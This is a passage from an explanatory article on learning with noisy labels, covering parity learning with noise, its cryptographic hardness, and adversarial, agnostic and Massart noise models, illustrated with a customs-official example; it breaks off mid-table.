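Kearns proved that no other property does much better. For any property, the variance of the true answer across all the parities is at most 1/2^(n+2). Whoever answers the query can therefore always give the average over all parities. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average, this reply is within the tolerance α for all but at most a share 1/(α² · 2^(n+2)) of the parities. With 100 attributes and α = 0.001, each query excludes at most about 2 × 10^−25 of them, so almost every parity is still possible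 after a trillion queries.

This proof needs no assumption about computing time. In 1994, Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst and four colleagues, including Kearns, extended it to other classes. Two rules are nearly uncorrelated if they agree almost exactly as often as they disagree. If a class contains d rules that are nearly uncorrelated in pairs, a learner needs at least ½ · d^(1/3) queries, or else a tolerance of 2/d^(1/3) or finer, to do noticeably better than guessing. Parities have d = 2^n but a VC dimension of only n, so a class can need few examples and still need exponentially many queries.

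Parities seem to be an unusual case. In *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, Feldman (2016) described solving linear equations over a finite field, which includes parity learning, as the only known problem that is far harder with statistical queries than without them. Feldman also called Gaussian elimination too brittle for more realistic statistical problems.

### Adding fewer labels

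Gaussian elimination needs few examples, but it adds many labels together. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm uses far more examples so that each sum includes fewer labels. It splits the attributes into blocks and zeroes out one whole block at a time.

Take 64 attributes in four blocks of 16, with uniformly random inputs and η = 0.1.

1. Draw 4 × 2^16 = 262,144 examples.
2. Group the examples by the contents of their last block. Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible values, so there are at most that many groups.
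3. In each group, pick one example at random, add it to each of the others (attributes and labels, modulo 2) and then discard it. Since the members of a group have identical last blocks, the sums have only zeros there.
4. Do the same with the third block, then the second. Each round discards at most 65,536 examples, so at least 65,536 remain. They have zeros everywhere except in the first block, and each is a sum of at most eight original examples.
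5. Look for an example with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. One turns up with probability of about 63%. Its label is an estimate of c₁ that is right at least 58% of the time.
6. Repeat with fresh examples and take a majority vote. Reorder the attributes to find the other c_i in the same way.

The method doesn't use the labels to choose what to add, so the errors in a sum remain independent and the formula for s labels applies. About 500 votes per attribute are enough to get all 64 right with 95% probability. That takes around 800 batches, or 200 million examples, and the same examples can be used for every attribute.

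With more blocks, each block is shorter and has fewer possible values, so the algorithm needs fewer examples, but each extra block doubles the length of the sums. Blum and colleagues chose about ½ log₂ n blocks of 2n/log₂ n bits. A sum then contains at most about ½√n labels, and the number of votes, 2^O(√n), is small compared with the number of examples in a batch. Both the running time and the number of examples are 2^O(n/log n) for any fixed noise rate below 1/2.

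Blum and colleagues' method improves on gambling only for large problems. With 64 attributes and 10% noise, gambling takes about 850 attempts. With 1,000 attributes and 25% noise, gambling takes about 10^125 attempts and their method, with five blocks, needs about 10^72 examples, so neither is feasible.

There are shorter sums than the ones the algorithm finds. Among the 262,144 examples there are, on average, about ten sets of four whose sum is the example that the algorithm looks for in step 5, and a sum of four labels is right 70% of the time. Nobody knows how to find such sets quickly in general. Blum and colleagues pointed out that a fast method for finding sums at most a constant factor longer than the shortest would cut the time to 2^O(√n).

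They also asked whether a learner could manage with far fewer examples. In 2005, Vadim Lyubashevsky gave a method that needs only n^(1+γ) examples, for any small constant γ, and takes time 2^O(n/log log n). It creates extra examples by adding up random groups of the real ones, then runs the block algorithm on them.

This approach also works with adversarial label errors when the inputs are uniform. Feldman and colleagues showed in 2009 how to turn parity learning with such errors into parity learning with random flips. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes that combining this reduction with the block algorithm again gives a running time below 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0.

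### Learnable with noise but not from statistical queries

The block algorithm also shows that statistical queries don't cover everything a learner can do with noisy labels. Suppose the official records n = 65,536 attributes and knows that the rule is a parity of some of the first 64. The official can ignore the other attributes and follow the steps above. With a tolerance of 0.001, a learner restricted to statistical queries would need at least 37 trillion queries to rule out half of the candidate parities.

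The 64 is the product of log₂ n = 16 and log₂ log₂ n = 4, and the same method works for every n. With log₂ log₂ n blocks of log₂ n bits, each block has n possible values and each sum has at most ½ log₂ n labels. For a fixed noise rate, the advantage of such a sum over random guessing shrinks only like a power of 1/n, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time. The number of candidate parities is n^(log₂ log₂ n), which eventually outgrows every polynomial, as does the work of a statistical-query learner.

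Blum and colleagues called this gap "rather small", since log₂ log₂ n grows slowly. The gap also depends on keeping the noise rate fixed. The block algorithm doesn't meet Angluin and Laird's standard of efficiency, which requires time polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η_b). On this problem its running time stays polynomial in n for noise rates up to 1/2 − 2^(−√(log n)), but not up to 1/2 − 1/n.

Blum and colleagues showed that letting a query concern up to order log n examples at once doesn't help a learner that only has to beat guessing. Queries about n examples at once would be enough to learn parities, because the learner could ask how often elimination on n random examples gives c_i = 1. But there is no general way to answer such queries from noisy data.

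### Why the hardness is an assumption

*Learning parity with noise* (LPN) is the problem of finding a parity from uniformly random inputs with randomly flipped labels. If no polynomial-time algorithm solves it, the answer to Angluin and Laird's question is yes. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. This is because if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the parity that disagrees with the fewest labels, and that algorithm solves LPN.

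Assuming that P ≠ NP doesn't settle the question either. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (ten Cate, 2026) shows that, under this assumption, no fast method can reliably find a parity that beats guessing by a fixed margin on an arbitrary sample, even when some parity fits nearly all of it. But this result, like Angluin and Laird's theorem about "and" rules, covers samples built to be difficult, and random inputs with randomly flipped labels might be easier.

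Cryptographers would like a proof that random instances are as hard as the worst ones. They have something close to this for *learning with errors* (LWE), a relative of LPN that uses a modulus larger than 2 and adds small numerical errors instead of flips. Anyone who could solve random LWE instances could also solve the worst cases of certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Zvika Brakerski and colleagues proved the first such result for LPN in 2019, according to Yu and Zhang, who extended it in *Smoothing Out Binary Linear Codes and Worst-case Sub-exponential Hardness for LPN* (2020).

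Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, explain why these results are weak. Adding up random groups of about n/log n equations makes an arbitrary system of noisy equations look random, but the errors accumulate as they do in elimination, so the resulting random problem has a noise rate very close to 1/2. For the sums to keep any information, the original noise rate can be at most of order (log n)²/n, which is barely above the rate at which Prange's method is fast. Bogdanov and colleagues found that a decoder can handle even this rate if it has advice about the inputs, prepared in advance with no time limit.

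Aggarwal and colleagues use smaller groups, so fewer errors accumulate. It is enough that no fast algorithm can distinguish their sums from truly random ones. This brings the noise rate down to n^(−α) for any constant α below 1. But they have to assume that two related decoding problems are hard for the same worst-case system, and they know of no independent study of that assumption.

### What cryptographers do with it

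A problem that is easy with a secret and hard without it is useful for encryption. Suppose two people share a secret parity. To send one bit, the sender draws a random input, computes its label, flips the label with probability η, adds the message bit and sends the result along with the input. The receiver subtracts the correct label and recovers the bit with error probability η. Repetition or an error-correcting code can remove these errors. An eavesdropper who knows some of the messages can subtract them, but this leaves only a list of inputs with noisy labels.

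Cryptographers first relied on this problem in the early 1990s to generate numbers that look random. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) lists later uses in secret-key encryption, message authentication and zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

Public-key encryption, where the two people share no secret beforehand, needs much less noise. In Michael Alekhnovich's 2003 approach, the public key is a list of noisy examples, and the sender adds up a random selection of roughly √n of them, where n is the number of attributes. The receiver can decode the message only if the sum of their labels is right noticeably more than half the time, so the noise rate has to be around 1/√n. With 10,000 attributes, that is 1%, and a sum of 100 labels is right about 57% of the time. The lower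 noise also makes attacks easier. An attacker who repeatedly picks examples in the hope that all of them are clean would need about 10^44 attempts here, compared with about 10^458 at a noise rate of 10%.

### Where the problem stands in late 2026

In September 2026, Kothari and colleagues described the algorithms of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman and of Lyubashevsky as still the state of the art after more than 20 years, and ten Cate listed efficient learning of noisy parities as an open problem. Kothari and colleagues also looked for evidence that faster algorithms are impossible. The usual approach is to prove limits for the *sum-of-squares hierarchy*, a powerful family of optimisation methods that includes the best known algorithms for a version of LPN with only a few attributes in each equation. They found that on dense equations these methods need time of about 2^Ω(n), while an algorithm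 in the style of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman takes 2^O(n/log n). A limit on sum-of-squares methods therefore does not establish how fast other algorithms can solve LPN.

In October, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)) for a formula with n variables. This is slower than the block algorithm, so it wouldn't help a learner with plenty of examples, even if someone could write LPN as a formula with only n variables.

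With such a compact formula, the new algorithm would be faster than Lyubashevsky's for a learner with few examples. But each LPN equation involves about half the attributes, and the obvious formula for n equations has around n² variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that, for other problems, the advantage over exponential time already disappears at n log n variables.

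At the end of November, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm, found by AI, for structured versions of LWE that underlie two new encryption standards. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes its running time as quasi-polynomial, with constants that apparently make it impractical. An update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) adds that the computation required also grows exponentially with the rank of the lattice, and Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The algorithm exploits algebraic patterns that designers build into the inputs, but LPN's inputs are uniformly random and have no such patterns.

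Neither result breaks LPN. But the main evidence that LPN is hard is that decades of attempts to solve it efficiently have failed, and this evidence is weaker now that AI has overturned a conjecture that had withstood similar efforts.

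## What if the errors are chosen to mislead?

When labels flip at random, the correct labels outnumber the errors in a large enough sample. The smuggling gang that Angluin and Laird imagined would not spread its errors so evenly. Valiant's *malicious noise* model covers the worst such a gang could do. For each example, with probability η, an adversary may replace both the input and the label.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, gave the adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the target, the distribution of inputs and the learner's internal state. They also had in mind faulty machines and bad transmission lines, which can corrupt data unpredictably. Since a PAC learner has to cope with any distribution of inputs, they saw no reason to assume that the errors would follow a simple pattern. Valiant had suggested that learning might be feasible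 only when such errors are very rare, and Kearns and Li confirmed this by finding how rare they have to be.

### Two rules, one set of data

Suppose a tenth of all travellers carry violin cases, and the official has to choose between "flag violinists" and "flag nobody". The wrong rule misjudges a tenth of travellers, which counts as failure when ε = 0.1. Whenever the adversary gets a chance, it sends a violinist with the wrong label. If violinists are smugglers, a gang member walks through with an empty violin case, and if they are innocent, the gang plants contraband on one.

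Let η be 1/11, so that about 100 of every 1,100 travellers come from the adversary.

| | If violinists are smugglers | If violinists are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, no violin case | 900 "innocent" | 900 "innocent" |
| Genuine violinists | 100 "smuggler" | 100 "innocent" |
| Violinists from the adversary | 100 "innocent" | 100 "smuggler" |
| All violinists in the sample | 100 "smuggler", 100 "innocent" | 100 "smuggler", 100 "innocent" |

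The official sees the same data in both cases, however many travellers arrive. Any method that reliably chooses the right rule in one case therefore chooses the wrong one in the other.

In general, the two labels appear equally often when (1 − η)ε = η, or η = ε/(1 + ε). At higher rates the adversary can keep them equally frequent by corrupting fewer examples than it could. So no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). The proof applies to any class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, which covers nearly every class of interest.

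For ε = 0.1 the limit is about 9.1%, and for ε = 0.01 it is just under 1%. Under random flips, the official can reach any accuracy at any error rate below 50%. Random flips at 9.1% would change only 9.1% of the violinists' labels, but this adversary makes all its errors on violinists and also sends extra violinists.

### Below the limit

Angluin and Laird showed that minimising disagreements works at every rate η of adversarial examples below ε/(1 + ε). The target disagrees only with examples from the adversary, so its disagreement rate is at most η. A rule with an error of ε or more disagrees with at least a share ε of the genuine examples, so its disagreement rate is at least ε(1 − η). The target's rate is lower whenever η < ε(1 − η), which rearranges to η < ε/(1 + ε), the limit of Kearns and Li.

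The sample has to be large enough to reveal the gap between the two rates, which closes as η approaches the limit. Putting this gap into Theorem 2 in place of ε(1 − 2η) gives the following figures for a million rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| η | Target's rate, at most | Bad rule's rate, at least | Travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.9% | 4,430 |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 17,300 |
| 8% | 8% | 9.2% | 244,000 |
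| 9% | 9% | 9.1% | 35 million |

Fast methods often tolerate less error. Valiant's learner for "and" rules uses only positive examples and keeps every condition that few of them fail, so the adversary can concentrate the errors on a single condition. With M possible conditions, Angluin and Laird's version of this method tolerates error rates below ε/(M + ε). For 20 attributes (M = 40) and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.25%.

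Kearns and Li improved on this by using negative examples as well. They also gave evidence that a fast learner that outputs "and" rules may never reach the 9.1%. Getting close to it would require a better approximation method for *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest groups that together include everybody. But they found a fast learner that reaches the full limit for rules that depend only on how many attributes a traveller has.

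They also showed how to convert any fast learner that works on clean labels into one that tolerates a few malicious errors. If the original learner needs m examples, the converted one withstands a malicious error rate of order (log m)/m, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025). For m = 1,000, that is roughly 0.7%. At this rate, a sample of 1,000 examples has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing no errors, so the learner can keep drawing samples and testing the resulting rules until one works.

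### An adversary who may change only labels

Sloan (1989), in *Computational Learning Theory*, studied a weaker adversary. Travellers arrive naturally, and a coin flip gives the adversary control of each one's label with probability η. Sloan proved that Theorem 2 still holds, with the same number of examples and any η_b below 1/2. With a million rules and a limit of 20%, the official needs 9,750 travellers whether the errors are accidental or deliberate.

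The proof starts from a sample in which the adversary has used every chance to give a wrong label. This is the same as a sample with random flips, so the target probably has fewer disagreements with the labels than any bad rule. If the adversary restores one true label, the target has one fewer disagreement. A bad rule also has one fewer if it agrees with the target about that traveller, and one more otherwise. The target's lead therefore stays the same or grows by two, so restoring more labels can't remove it.

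Diochnos points out that the name "malicious" seems paradoxical, because this adversary produces fewer wrong labels than random flips at the same rate. The only extra thing it can do is leave a label alone, which never helps a bad rule. It cannot add extra violinists to the data or choose whose labels it gets the chance to change. At η = 0.4, at least about 60% of the violinists' labels are still right, whatever it does.

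Sloan also found that a disagreement minimiser can be more vulnerable to random errors in the attributes than to malicious errors in the labels. Suppose all violinists are smugglers, everybody else is innocent, and a clerk randomly records "violin case" wrongly for 12% of travellers. Among 1,000 travellers, 88 of the 100 violinists still appear as violinists, but so do 108 of the 900 innocent people. The rule "flag violinists" then has 120 disagreements and "flag nobody" has 100, so the method selects "flag nobody". It fails in this way once the clerk's error rate passes 10%, the share of violinists. In general, Sloan proved that minimising disagreements cannot tolerate a random attribute error rate of ε or more.

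Quinlan's experiments had found the opposite, that wrong labels generally do more harm than wrong attributes. Sloan's suggested explanation was that PAC learning has to succeed on the worst possible distribution of inputs, which experiments don't usually test. (Adversarial attribute errors are harder still. In *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning* (Sloan, 1992), Sloan withdrew a fast algorithm that was supposed to handle them.)

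### Choosing which labels to spoil

Sloan's thesis extended the label result to an adversary who sees the whole sample before choosing which labels to change, up to a share η of them. This corollary is false. If 100 of 1,000 travellers are violinists, the adversary can change 51 of the violinists' labels, which is only 5.1% of the sample. Most of the violinists' labels are then wrong, so the rule with the fewest disagreements is wrong about every violinist.

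If a false label moves from a traveller on whom the target and a bad rule agree to one on whom they differ, the target's lead in matching labels shrinks by two. This contradicts Sloan's argument that moving a false label from one traveller to another does no harm. The adversary can't make such moves when a coin flip decides which labels it may falsify.

Diochnos gives an example that works even when no particular kind of traveller is common. Suppose the official records 20 attributes, each present or absent with equal probability, and considers rules that depend only on how many a traveller has. Such a rule gives the same answer to everybody in a *layer*, meaning all the travellers with the same number of attributes. The adversary chooses some layers that together hold slightly more than a share ε of all travellers, and changes just over half of the labels in each. For ε = 0.1 and 100,000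 travellers, it could choose these three:

| Number of attributes | Expected travellers | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,479 | 740 |
| 7 | 7,393 | 3,697 |
| 15 | 1,479 | 740 |
| Total | 10,351 | 5,177 |

The rule with the fewest disagreements takes the majority label in each layer, so it is wrong about everyone in these three layers. By changing 5.2% of the labels, the adversary has caused an error of 10.35%. If it could change only labels picked at random at the same rate, it could have changed only about 380 of the 7,393 labels in the largest of these layers. With more attributes the layers become thinner, so the adversary can choose layers whose total share is closer to ε. Any budget above ε/2 is therefore enough to defeat a disagreement minimiser when there are enough attributes and examples.

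Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, let the adversary choose which examples to replace, inputs included. They proved that no learner whose rule gives definite answers can guarantee an error below 2η. Under malicious noise the corresponding figure is η/(1 − η), about half as large when η is small. It is smaller because the malicious adversary's chances come at random and mostly fall on people without violin cases. That adversary can add false violinists but can't choose to remove true ones, so it needs 100 false examples to balance 100 true ones. An adversary who picks the examples needs only 50 changes, because each one turns a true label into a false one.

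### Learning without assumptions about the labels

Agnostic learning makes no assumption about how labels relate to inputs. The learner aims to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. Examples still come independently from a fixed distribution, but the distribution is now over inputs and labels together. David Haussler developed this setting in 1992, and Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie studied it further in 1994.

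If there is a target, this amounts to an adversary who chooses in advance a way of labelling travellers that differs from the target's at a rate of at most η. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proved that, for learners restricted to statistical queries, this adversary is equivalent to one who sees the sample before choosing which labels to change. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) cites a later proof that the equivalence holds for all learners, up to polynomial factors in examples and computing time.

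Agnostic learning needs more examples than learning from clean labels. Suppose the class contains only "flag everybody" and "flag nobody". If 55% of travellers are labelled "smuggler", the two rules' disagreement rates differ by 0.1, and a majority vote of about 270 travellers finds the better rule with 95% probability. If the figure is 50.5%, the difference is 0.01, and the official needs about 27,000 travellers. Ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many examples, compared with ten times as many when the labels are clean. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) proved that no learner can avoid this 1/ε² growth in general when even the best rule disagrees with some labels.

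Computing time can be a worse problem. The learner can correct noisy frequencies when labels are flipped at random, but arbitrary errors follow no formula that would allow this. The hardness results for arbitrary lists of examples, such as the one for "and" rules, therefore apply directly.

Agnostic learning also gives a weaker guarantee about the true labels. Suppose the smugglers are exactly the fifth of travellers who carry violin cases, and searchers miss the contraband in half of those violin cases. "Flag violinists" and "flag nobody" then each disagree with 10% of the searchers' labels. A learner that chooses either rule meets the agnostic standard, but "flag violinists" is always right and "flag nobody" is wrong about 20% of travellers. If the searchers miss slightly more than half, "flag nobody" has the lower disagreement rate. If they never open a violin case, it agrees with every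 label even though it misses every smuggler.

Regret has the same weakness, since it also counts mistakes against the labels. In general, if the labels differ from the target's answers at a rate η, a rule that matches the labels as well as the target does can disagree with the target at a rate of up to 2η. A good agnostic score is therefore enough if the official wants to predict the outcome of a search, but not if the official wants to find out who is smuggling.

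### Comparing the adversaries

Given unlimited computing time, minimising disagreements limits the error to about η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and about 2η against an adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt. Blanc and colleagues asked whether the gap is wider for fast learners, and the answer depends on what the learner may assume about the inputs.

If the learner has to work for every distribution, the two adversaries are nearly equivalent. Blanc and colleagues proved that a fast learner with error ε under malicious noise can be converted into one with error about ε(1 − η) + η against the adversary who picks which examples to corrupt. For learners that give definite answers, the best possible error under malicious noise is η/(1 − η). The converted learner then has error about 2η, which is also the best possible.

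Making the learner more reliable was a preliminary step, but it was surprisingly difficult. The usual method is to train the learner several times and keep the rule that does best on held-out test examples. But an adversary who sees everything can tailor its errors to the test examples too, so Blanc and colleagues had to find a more delicate procedure.

If the learner has to work only for one known distribution, an adversary who picks which examples to corrupt can be much harder to handle than malicious noise. The proof assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Then for any factor r, however large, there is a class that a fast learner can learn accurately with malicious noise at some rate η, but that no fast learner can predict with even 51% accuracy when the adversary picks which examples to corrupt, up to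 a share η/r.

The learner that succeeds there uses inputs that appear with both labels. At least one copy of each such input must come from the adversary, which reveals something about the adversary's behaviour. For learners that ignore such pairs, the gap shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate. A malicious adversary needs two additions to imitate one replacement, because it must add a copy of the genuine example with the opposite label to cancel it, and then add a false example.

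All the limits on accuracy so far apply to rules that give definite answers. In the violin example with η = 1/11, the official could toss a coin for each violinist and be wrong about 5% of travellers on average, whichever rule is true. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that random answers can at best halve the malicious limit. With a reasonable number of examples, they could reduce it only to six sevenths. Blanc achieved the full halving in 2026, using a random choice among majority votes of up to seven rules from the class, and also settled the best errors for the other adversaries. At η = 0.1 they are:

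| Adversary | Definite answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η), 11.1% | half of that, 5.6% |
| Picks which examples to replace | 2η, 20% | 1.5η, 15% |
| The same, but the learner knows the input distribution | 2η, 20% | η, 10% |
| Picks which labels to change | 2η, 20% | η, 10% |

The official needs to answer at random only when some kinds of traveller are common. Otherwise the official can toss a coin once for each kind in advance and use the results as a fixed rule. In the layer example there are about a million kinds, each very rare. Tossing a coin for each kind in the three spoiled layers would cut the error from 10.35% to about 5.2%, although the rule would no longer depend only on the number of attributes.

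Blanc also proved that no single learner can reach the best error both under malicious noise and against the adversary who picks labels, so an official who wants the full benefit of random answers has to know which kind of adversary they face. With definite answers, minimising disagreements is optimal against every adversary in the table.

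## What if some examples are mislabelled more often than others?

Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements works when labels are flipped at random, all at the same rate, as long as that rate is below 1/2. Angluin and Laird showed that it can fail when the flip rate depends on the traveller, even if fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

Their example, adapted to the customs post, has two kinds of traveller. A tenth carry violin cases and are all smugglers, and everybody else is innocent. Searches reach the wrong conclusion for 60% of the travellers with violin cases and 48% of the others.

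| Rule | Disagreements about violinists | Disagreements about others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flag violinists" (the target) | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432 | 0.492 |
| "Flag nobody" | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432 | 0.472 |

Only 49.2% of the labels are wrong, but the wrong rule still matches more of the labels than the target does. Searching more travellers makes the official more likely to choose the wrong rule.

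The rule "flag nobody" better predicts what the next search will report, which was Vapnik's goal, but it catches no smugglers.

No other method could solve the official's problem, because the labels would look the same if violinists were innocent and 40% of their searches went wrong. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved a general limit of this kind in *Label Noise*. Suppose the noisy labels may favour the wrong answer, or neither answer, for a share s of the inputs. On yes-or-no questions, no learner can then guarantee an error less than s/2 above the best possible, however many examples it sees. Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, as if they were clean, guarantees an error at most s above the best possible, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. With s = 0.1, s/2 is 5 percentage points and s is 10.

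### When every flip rate is below one half

The violinists cause the trouble because their flip rate is above 1/2. Write η(x) for the probability that traveller x gets a wrong label. If a rule and the target give x different answers, the rule disagrees with the label with probability 1 − η(x), and the target with probability η(x). Each such traveller therefore adds 1 − 2η(x), times their share of the traffic, to the rule's disagreement rate minus the target's. If η(x) is below 1/2 for everybody, this amount is always positive, so the target has the lowest disagreement rate of all rules.

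The order of the other rules can still change. Suppose rule A is wrong about 10% of travellers, and their labels are always right. Rule B is wrong about a different 20%, and their labels are flipped 40% of the time. Rule A's disagreement rate is 0.1 above the target's, and rule B's is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04 above it. If the class contains both rules but not the target, the official will choose B, which makes twice as many errors.

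*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extends the result to cases where the true label is uncertain, for instance if 70% of violinists smuggle. If smugglers and innocent people of the same kind are mislabelled at the same rate, and that rate is below 1/2, the best yes-or-no answer for each kind stays the same.

If the official knows an upper bound η_b on the flip rates, the sample doesn't have to be larger than for random flips at rate η_b. As with Sloan's adversary, making some labels more reliable never helps a bad rule beat the target, so the direct-comparison formula for that rate still works. For a million rules with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and η_b = 0.2, it gives the same 843 travellers as before.

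The bound has to cover the highest mislabelling rate, which can require many examples. If searches went wrong 48% of the time for violinists too, the target would have the lower disagreement rate by only 0.004, and the formula would require about 46,000 travellers to choose between two rules.

### The Massart and Tsybakov conditions

*Massart noise* is noise that satisfies

η(x) ≤ η_b < 1/2 for every input x

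Massart noise takes its name from a 2006 paper by Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec, but it is equivalent to the noise produced by Sloan's adversary, who may change only labels. If η_b is 0.2 and the adversary gives a certain kind of traveller a false label at one in four opportunities, that kind has a flip rate of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

*Tsybakov noise* has no fixed bound below 1/2. Instead, it limits how many inputs can have rates close to 1/2:

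Pr[1 − 2η(x) ≤ t] ≤ B · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1

Here B is a constant and α is the parameter, between 0 and 1, that sets the sample size. With B = 1 and α = 1/2, at most 10% of travellers can have flip rates of 0.45 or more, and at most 1% can have rates of 0.495 or more. With α = 3/4, at most 0.1% can have rates of 0.45 or more.

A bad rule can be harder to detect under this condition than under Massart noise, because its errors can fall on the travellers whose flip rates are nearest 1/2, where they raise the disagreement rate least. With B = 1 and α = 1/2, a rule with error d can have a disagreement rate only d²/2 above the target's. For d = 0.1 the gap is 0.005, compared with at least 0.06 for Massart noise with η_b = 0.2.

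### Why cleaner labels can upset a fast learner

With unlimited computing time, the official needs no more examples for Massart noise than for random flips. But the fast methods for random flips assume that everybody has the same flip rate. Kearns's correction formula, for example, divides by 1 − 2η, which no longer has a single value. Kearns could handle rates that change over time by shuffling the sample, but warned that letting errors depend on the input seems to severely limit what a learner can do efficiently, unless the dependence has some structure the learner can exploit.

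Sloan asked in 1988 whether any fast method could learn simple "or" rules under such noise. Avrim Blum's 2003 tutorial still listed a very modest version as open, in which at most 1% of each traveller's labels are wrong and the learner only needs a disagreement rate of 49%.

The difficulty is surprising, because Massart noise is equivalent to flipping labels at random at rate η_b and then correcting some of the flipped ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that removing errors can still break an algorithm. The fast learner for half-spaces moves its weights w by 0.2 units when the label agrees with its prediction and by 0.8 units when it disagrees. When the prediction is right and the flip rate is exactly 0.2, these movements cancel on average. If an example's label is always right, they don't cancel, and the example pulls w in its own direction even though the prediction was already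 correct.

That learner is in effect minimising an average penalty. A traveller at distance |w·x| from the boundary costs 0.8|w·x| if the label contradicts the prediction and earns a credit of 0.2|w·x| if it agrees. Suppose a tenth of travellers have the two attributes (0.1, 0.99) and always get correct labels, while the rest have (0.01, −0.01) and get wrong labels 20% of the time. The target looks only at the first attribute and flags anybody for whom it is positive, so all of them are smugglers. (Adding innocent travellers who are mirror images of these would not change the sums.)

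| Weights | Penalty from the clean tenth | Penalty from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | −0.0020 | 0 | −0.0020 |
| (0.46, 0.89), the minimum | −0.0185 | +0.0023 | −0.0162 |

The weights with the lowest penalty misclassify about 90% of travellers. Those travellers lie so close to the boundary that misclassifying them adds little to the penalty, while the clean tenth lie far from the boundary and greatly reduce the penalty.

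Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) proved in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that switching to another convex penalty would not solve the problem. For every convex penalty, there are cases with Massart noise where the half-space that minimises it does no better than guessing, even if the target has a margin.

### Settling one region at a time

The same paper still found a way to use the penalty. In the example, the learned weights give the right answer for the travellers far from the boundary, and the algorithm keeps only those answers.

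1. Find weights w that nearly minimise the average penalty on the travellers not yet settled. The penalty uses η_b + ε in place of 0.2 and 1 − η_b − ε in place of 0.8.
2. Find a distance T such that the rule has the lowest disagreement rate on the travellers at least that far from its boundary, provided they make up a reasonable share of those left.
3. Settle these travellers with the current rule and set them aside.
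4. Repeat with the others until fewer than a share ε remain.

In the example, the clean tenth lies 0.93 from the boundary and the rest only 0.004. The first round classifies the clean tenth correctly, and the second does the same for everybody else. The final rule is a list of half-spaces, each with a threshold distance. A new traveller gets the answer of the first half-space whose boundary is at least that distance away.

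A suitable distance always exists. Inputs have length at most 1, so if T is a random number between 0 and 1, a traveller lies beyond T with probability |w·x|. The average penalty is therefore the average, over all T, of the amount by which the disagreement rate beyond T exceeds η_b + ε, times the share of travellers there. The target's penalty is negative because its disagreement rate is at most η_b for every traveller, so the minimum is negative too. The disagreement rate beyond T must therefore be below η_b + ε for at least one T.

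Since this holds in every round, the whole list has a disagreement rate of at most about η_b + ε. If the target has no margin, the algorithm first removes extreme inputs, much as Blum, Frieze and colleagues did for random flips. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any distribution of inputs, which settled Sloan's question, at least for this weaker goal.

### How far the guarantee can be from the best rule

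The target's disagreement rate is the average flip rate, often written OPT, which can be far below η_b. Suppose 1% of travellers have a flip rate of 20% and everybody else gets correct labels. Then OPT is 0.2%, but the algorithm only guarantees a disagreement rate of at most 20% + ε. If a tenth of travellers are smugglers, a rule that flags nobody meets that guarantee, with a disagreement rate of about 10%.

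There is strong evidence that no fast method can do much better in general. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) proved in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that no efficient statistical-query learner can guarantee a disagreement rate below a constant fraction of η_b. This holds even if OPT is as small as 2^(−(log n)^c), where n is the number of attributes and c is any constant below 1. When η_b is close to 1/2, the limit is close to η_b.

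The result cannot be extended to a much smaller OPT, because the problem becomes easy once OPT is well below 1/n. A sample large enough to learn from then has a good chance of containing no errors, and linear programming can find a half-space that fits it.

In the hard cases, the information about the label lies along one unknown direction. Along that direction, the inputs labelled "yes" and those labelled "no" have nearly the same average, and the averages of their squares, cubes and further powers are nearly the same too. A query gives almost no information unless it happens to test that direction.

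The proof covers only statistical-query methods, but Diakonikolas and Kane note that these include every known learning algorithm with a worthwhile guarantee, except those that use Gaussian elimination.

### Fewer examples and better-behaved inputs

Progress since 2019 has mostly reduced the number of examples needed to reach η_b + ε. These are the figures for half-spaces with margin γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms:

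| Efficient learner | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
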